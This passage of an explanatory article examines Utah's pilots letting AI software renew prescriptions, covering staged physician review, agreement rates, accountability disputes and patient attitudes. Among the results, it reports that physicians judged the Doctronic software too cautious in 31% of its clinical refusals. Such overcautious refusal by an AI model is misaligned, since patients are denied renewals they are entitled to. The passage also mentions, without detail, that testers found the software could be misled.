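### Utah's prescription trial

Utah is already testing a more limited arrangement, using software from Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions.

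The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. The software checks a prescription database for a newer order. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer the case to a physician, but it can't start a drug or change a dose.

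The list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectables for safety. But the list includes blood thinners and glimepiride, a diabetes tablet that can cause low blood sugar, especially in people with failing kidneys. If a patient's kidneys had worsened since their last blood test, a renewal could harm them much as the pump harmed the man on the ward. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record.

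Human review decreases in stages. Under the original agreement, physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review renewals after the renewals had gone to the pharmacy. They would then sample 5% to 10% a month. The state later tightened the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance to the next stage, and the office must approve the change.

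### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

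At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither physician found appropriate on the information available. Not all of those would cause harm. But the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could lower the count of inappropriate renewals but not raise it. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

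When the software declined to renew for clinical reasons, physicians considered it too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would probably let through more bad renewals too, unless the software also becomes better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the software. The office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit. After seven months, physicians were still approving every renewal in advance, so these results can't show how safe the software would be without that approval.

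A second Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, has explicit pass marks. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail that test, though the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently. Legion could also pass by luck. If its true agreement rate were 97%, it would have about a 13% chance of passing.

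### Who is responsible in Utah

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says this makes a practitioner accountable for each order, that professional licensing standards are unchanged, and that patients can still sue. Companies must insure against AI-related harm or cover it themselves. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that Doctronic says its malpractice policy explicitly covers its AI.

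The signed agreement fits poorly with the claim about licensing standards. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who relies on the AI, acts only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. An injured patient could still sue that physician, but the division would not discipline him for being the named prescriber. This weakens the argument for naming a physician, because he has less reason to watch the AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law who sits on the state's advisory group, told TechTarget that accountability for injuries was unclear.

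Doctors' organisations also objected to the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians (ACP) opposed letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time of approval, arguing that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness.

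The state has since gone further. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots announced in October. In one, Nolla Health's software scores photographs of acne and chooses a first-time prescription from a short list of skin treatments. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first. To advance, the software needs 95% agreement and must block every case it should. The lower pass mark is defensible because a wrong acne cream usually does little lasting harm.

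Utah can't decide whether any of this software is a medical device, because federal law governs that. State officials say only that the pilots leave FDA's authority intact. Doctronic's software would have trouble qualifying for the US exemption for decision support, since it deals directly with patients and is meant eventually to send renewals without a professional checking them first. A pharmacist can still question a renewal before the patient takes a tablet, a safeguard the man lacked because his pump put the insulin under his skin within minutes.

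### What patients say they want

Patients have said more about AI in general than about devices that treat them. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) used interviews and questionnaires to collect the views of 20 people in the UK in late 2024. Participants were cautiously optimistic, but all worried about some kind of harm, such as losing control over their care, discrimination or poor explanations. They thought several parties shared responsibility for preventing such harm, with regulators bearing the most.

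The researchers sought a wide range of views, and 17 participants identified with a minority or marginalised group. The study is useful for finding concerns that manufacturers might miss, but it can't show how common those concerns are. Another limitation is that participants discussed a hospital triage system whose findings a practitioner approves, not a device that gives treatment by itself.

In a larger American survey, the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 adults a broader question in December 2022, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, and the question didn't mention supervision or compensation. Researchers could learn more by describing the man on the ward to people who use insulin pumps and asking who they would want to explain the dose, who they would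 want to pay compensation, and whether a nurse's name on the form would reassure them.
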